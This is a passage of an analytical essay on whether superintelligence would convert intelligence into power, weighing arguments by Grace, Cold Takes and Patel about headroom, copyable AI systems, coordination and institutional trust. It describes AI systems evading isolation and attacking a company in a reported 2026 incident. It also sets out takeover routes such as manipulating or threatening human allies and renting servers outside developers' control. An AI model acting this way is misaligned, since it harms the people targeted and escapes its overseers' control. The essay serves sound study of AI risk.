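The slope must flatten wherever people are already close to the best possible performance. Grace calls the remaining distance "headroom", and it varies by task. A superintelligence could only draw with a careful human at noughts and crosses. It also couldn't design a fork worth twice as much as an ordinary one, since forks already do nearly everything people want from them. Other tasks have little headroom because they are too hard. The weather is chaotic, so tiny measurement errors grow until they ruin any forecast, and an AI probably couldn't predict it much further ahead than people can.

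Other tasks leave much more room for machines to outperform people. Before calculators existed, someone might have guessed that machines would do arithmetic far faster than people, who can keep only a few digits in mind. Grace expects large gains wherever thinking time is the bottleneck and doing a job twice as fast is worth twice as much. She thinks medicine would gain less, presumably because researchers have to wait to see how patients respond.

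A player in a contest can always benefit from being better than his opponent, but the total prize doesn't grow as players improve. Grace imagines superb AI prosecutors facing superb AI defence lawyers, with about the same share of defendants going to prison as before. Gaining power is largely a contest of this kind.

Grace's own guess is that the tasks that matter have a lot of headroom, though she doesn't think it obvious.

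### Knowledge that societies share

Grace's strongest objection is that the argument from exceptional people credits individuals with what societies did. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an ordinary person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Much of what Bob enjoys was produced by the intelligence of people who lived between Alice's time and his. He also benefits from banks, the Internet and other means of coordinating with millions of strangers. Grace argues that within modern society, geniuses live much like everyone else.

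If she is right, human-level intelligence on its own achieves "nearly nothing". A system twice as clever as any human could buy a larger share of what already exists, but it would not have technology twice as good, because each person adds very little to the technology everyone uses.

Grace notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted scientists of the century. An entity somewhat cleverer than one person should not be expected to design better weapons alone, since the right comparison is with about 100,000 people. She allows that a few individuals may have saved a large share of the work, but thinks they were more likely to be managers than scientists.

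Some achievements depend on the best individual rather than on total effort, as Grace acknowledges in a footnote. Suppose several people can solve mathematics problems of difficulty 9 and nobody can solve one of difficulty 10. The first AI to solve a 10 would be only slightly better than the best mathematician, but it would surpass all of humanity on that measure. A single decisive idea might give a system more power than its share of the world's thinking would suggest, though turning the idea into a weapon or a product would still take many workers.

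Grace's best guess is that AI systems would easily beat people at extracting information from humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating with one another, which would put them in an even stronger position than the comparison with individual geniuses suggests. Her reservations are that people learn some of this knowledge by living among others, and that designers build some of it into things like factories, in a form that even the owners may not be able to explain. She thinks AI systems could probably learn from both if people gave them the same access that humans have.

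Her argument therefore changes which evidence is relevant more than it lowers the estimate of what AI could do. If power comes from shared knowledge and coordination, we need evidence of how well AI systems would share knowledge and coordinate, which Napoleon's or Einstein's career can't provide.

### Systems that can be copied

The most direct reply to the Manhattan Project example is that developers can copy an AI system. If the project took 100,000 people three years, it used 300,000 person-years of work. One system as capable as an average worker, but 100 times as fast, would need 3,000 years to do that work. A million copies working at 10 times human speed would need about 11 days. These estimates cover only thinking time, and most of the project's workers were building and running plants. Amodei, who expects powerful AI to run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, warns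 that the physical world may respond too slowly for it to use all that speed.

The Cold Takes blog essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* gives a higher estimate. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. The essay uses published estimates of both amounts for a future system that can do anything a person working remotely could do. Whoever trained such a system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That would be more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The number is speculative, but the argument doesn't depend on superintelligence, because a population of that size with ordinary human abilities could threaten humanity if its members worked together against it.

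Patel likewise argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* that the collective advantages of AI "have nothing to do with raw IQ". Developers can copy and merge AI systems in ways impossible with people. A commenter on Patel's essay about intelligence and power suggests that one system might also combine a great physicist's understanding with Trump's feel for people, and then run as thousands of cooperating copies. People rarely have both abilities, and in Shockley's model the combination would achieve much more than either alone.

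A system that can be copied therefore resembles an organisation more than a person, and corporations are the obvious precedent. Grace points out that corporations already have their own goals, seek power and do things no individual could, but that people have kept the resulting problems under control. She says that if the usual argument about AI were sound, it would seem to prove that corporations will destroy the world too. However, a corporation has to hire people, who want different things and can resign or talk to the police, and training a new expert takes years. Copies of an AI system might have none of these limits.

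Copies might also fail to cooperate, since different tasks and information could lead them to disagree about what to do. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, according to the AI research institute METR (2026). Roughly 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026).

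Grace thinks the power AI systems could gain depends on how much thinking they do in total and how much of it serves their own aims, not only on how many there are. Systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems equal to a million human civilisations probably could. Most of their thinking might go into work their owners gave them. If AI's share of the world's thinking grew over decades, people would have time to learn how to stop small attempts to gain power before they faced large ones.

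### Opponents who also have AI

People competing with an AI system will have AI too. Grace calls human-level capability a moving target. An AI artist would have worked much faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022, who could use image generators. In the linear model, a system at 10 SD does better than an average person 99% of the time. It does better only 59% of the time against a rival who is effectively at 9 SD from using almost equally good AI.

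Whether people with AI tools could keep up with independent AI systems depends on the task. Grace compares a person who is good at mental arithmetic with one who needs a calculator. Being good at mental arithmetic may save money on groceries, where each decision is small and quick, but both people can make an important investment equally well. She thinks people with tools might match independent AI systems on large, slow decisions but fall behind on fast ones. But Gwern reports that by 2018, adding a human partner to a Go program no longer improved its play. People may still keep control of decisions they no longer help make, as owners often do with companies they don't manage.

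Cold Takes argues that a balance of power between companies and governments would not help if their AI systems joined forces against humans. The outcome would then depend on how many AI systems there are and what resources they have, compared with humanity. This follows only if the systems share an aim and are willing to cooperate, which the essay assumes. If they mostly served their rival owners, each would be an obstacle to the others. The careers of exceptional people provide no evidence about which is more likely. Cortés found allies because the Tlaxcalans had their own quarrel with the Aztecs, and AI systems would need some comparable reason to side with one another.

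### Offices, money and trust

A clever person's power also depends on whether he has a job, a vote or an office, and Grace notes that people may choose not to give AI systems any of these. Owners don't need to pay AI systems to work, so the owners would keep the money. Employers also have reason to avoid an AI system whose values they can't check, even if it does the job as well as a person.

The argument for AI takeover often assumes that greater intelligence will eventually overcome a rival's greater resources. Grace knows of no good reason to believe this. More intelligent systems could overcome that disadvantage through faster growth. For example, if AI systems owned 1% of the economy and their holdings grew by 30% a year while everyone else's grew by 3%, they would own half of the economy after about 20 years. But if the systems' owners collected all the profits, the systems' own share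 would never grow, however intelligent they were. Who keeps the profits depends on law and security as much as on intelligence.

People might hand over control anyway because it is profitable. Cold Takes predicts that companies will use huge numbers of AI systems throughout the economy, perhaps including some that operate robots and weapons. Patel's view that power comes from authority and trust is then less reassuring. Customers trust a bank and soldiers obey a ministry, so a system that ran the bank or advised the ministry could use that trust and authority without earning its own. Human owners could still limit the system by keeping a veto, as parliaments did with bad kings, unless it was capable enough to get around the veto.

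Cold Takes also suggests that AI systems could recruit human allies, for example through manipulation or threats, and have them rent servers outside the AI developers' control. Grace imagines AI systems persuading people that AIs are an oppressed minority who deserve more power. The persuasion experiments make it plausible that an AI could persuade someone in a single conversation, but their effects had largely faded months later, and an ally has to stay loyal for longer.

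### The form of the argument that survives

The possibility version still holds after these corrections. A superintelligence might gain enormous power from small beginnings, as a few people have, but this version doesn't show how likely that is.

The slope version of the argument holds only under certain conditions. If a system is far beyond the human range, and the slope there is at least as steep as it is among people, even a correlation of 0.3 gives the system a large advantage over any individual without comparable AI. To gain power over a whole society, it would also need lasting access to money or authority, and many copies that cooperate and don't all fail for the same reason. Its opponents would also have to lack equally good AI. Under those conditions, a superintelligence could become extremely powerful even though intelligence brings most people only modest gains.

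The success of geniuses and conquerors does not show that a superintelligence would dominate. That argument depends on an estimate of how much intelligence increases power, and the estimate is inflated by crediting winners' luck, armies and institutions to their minds.
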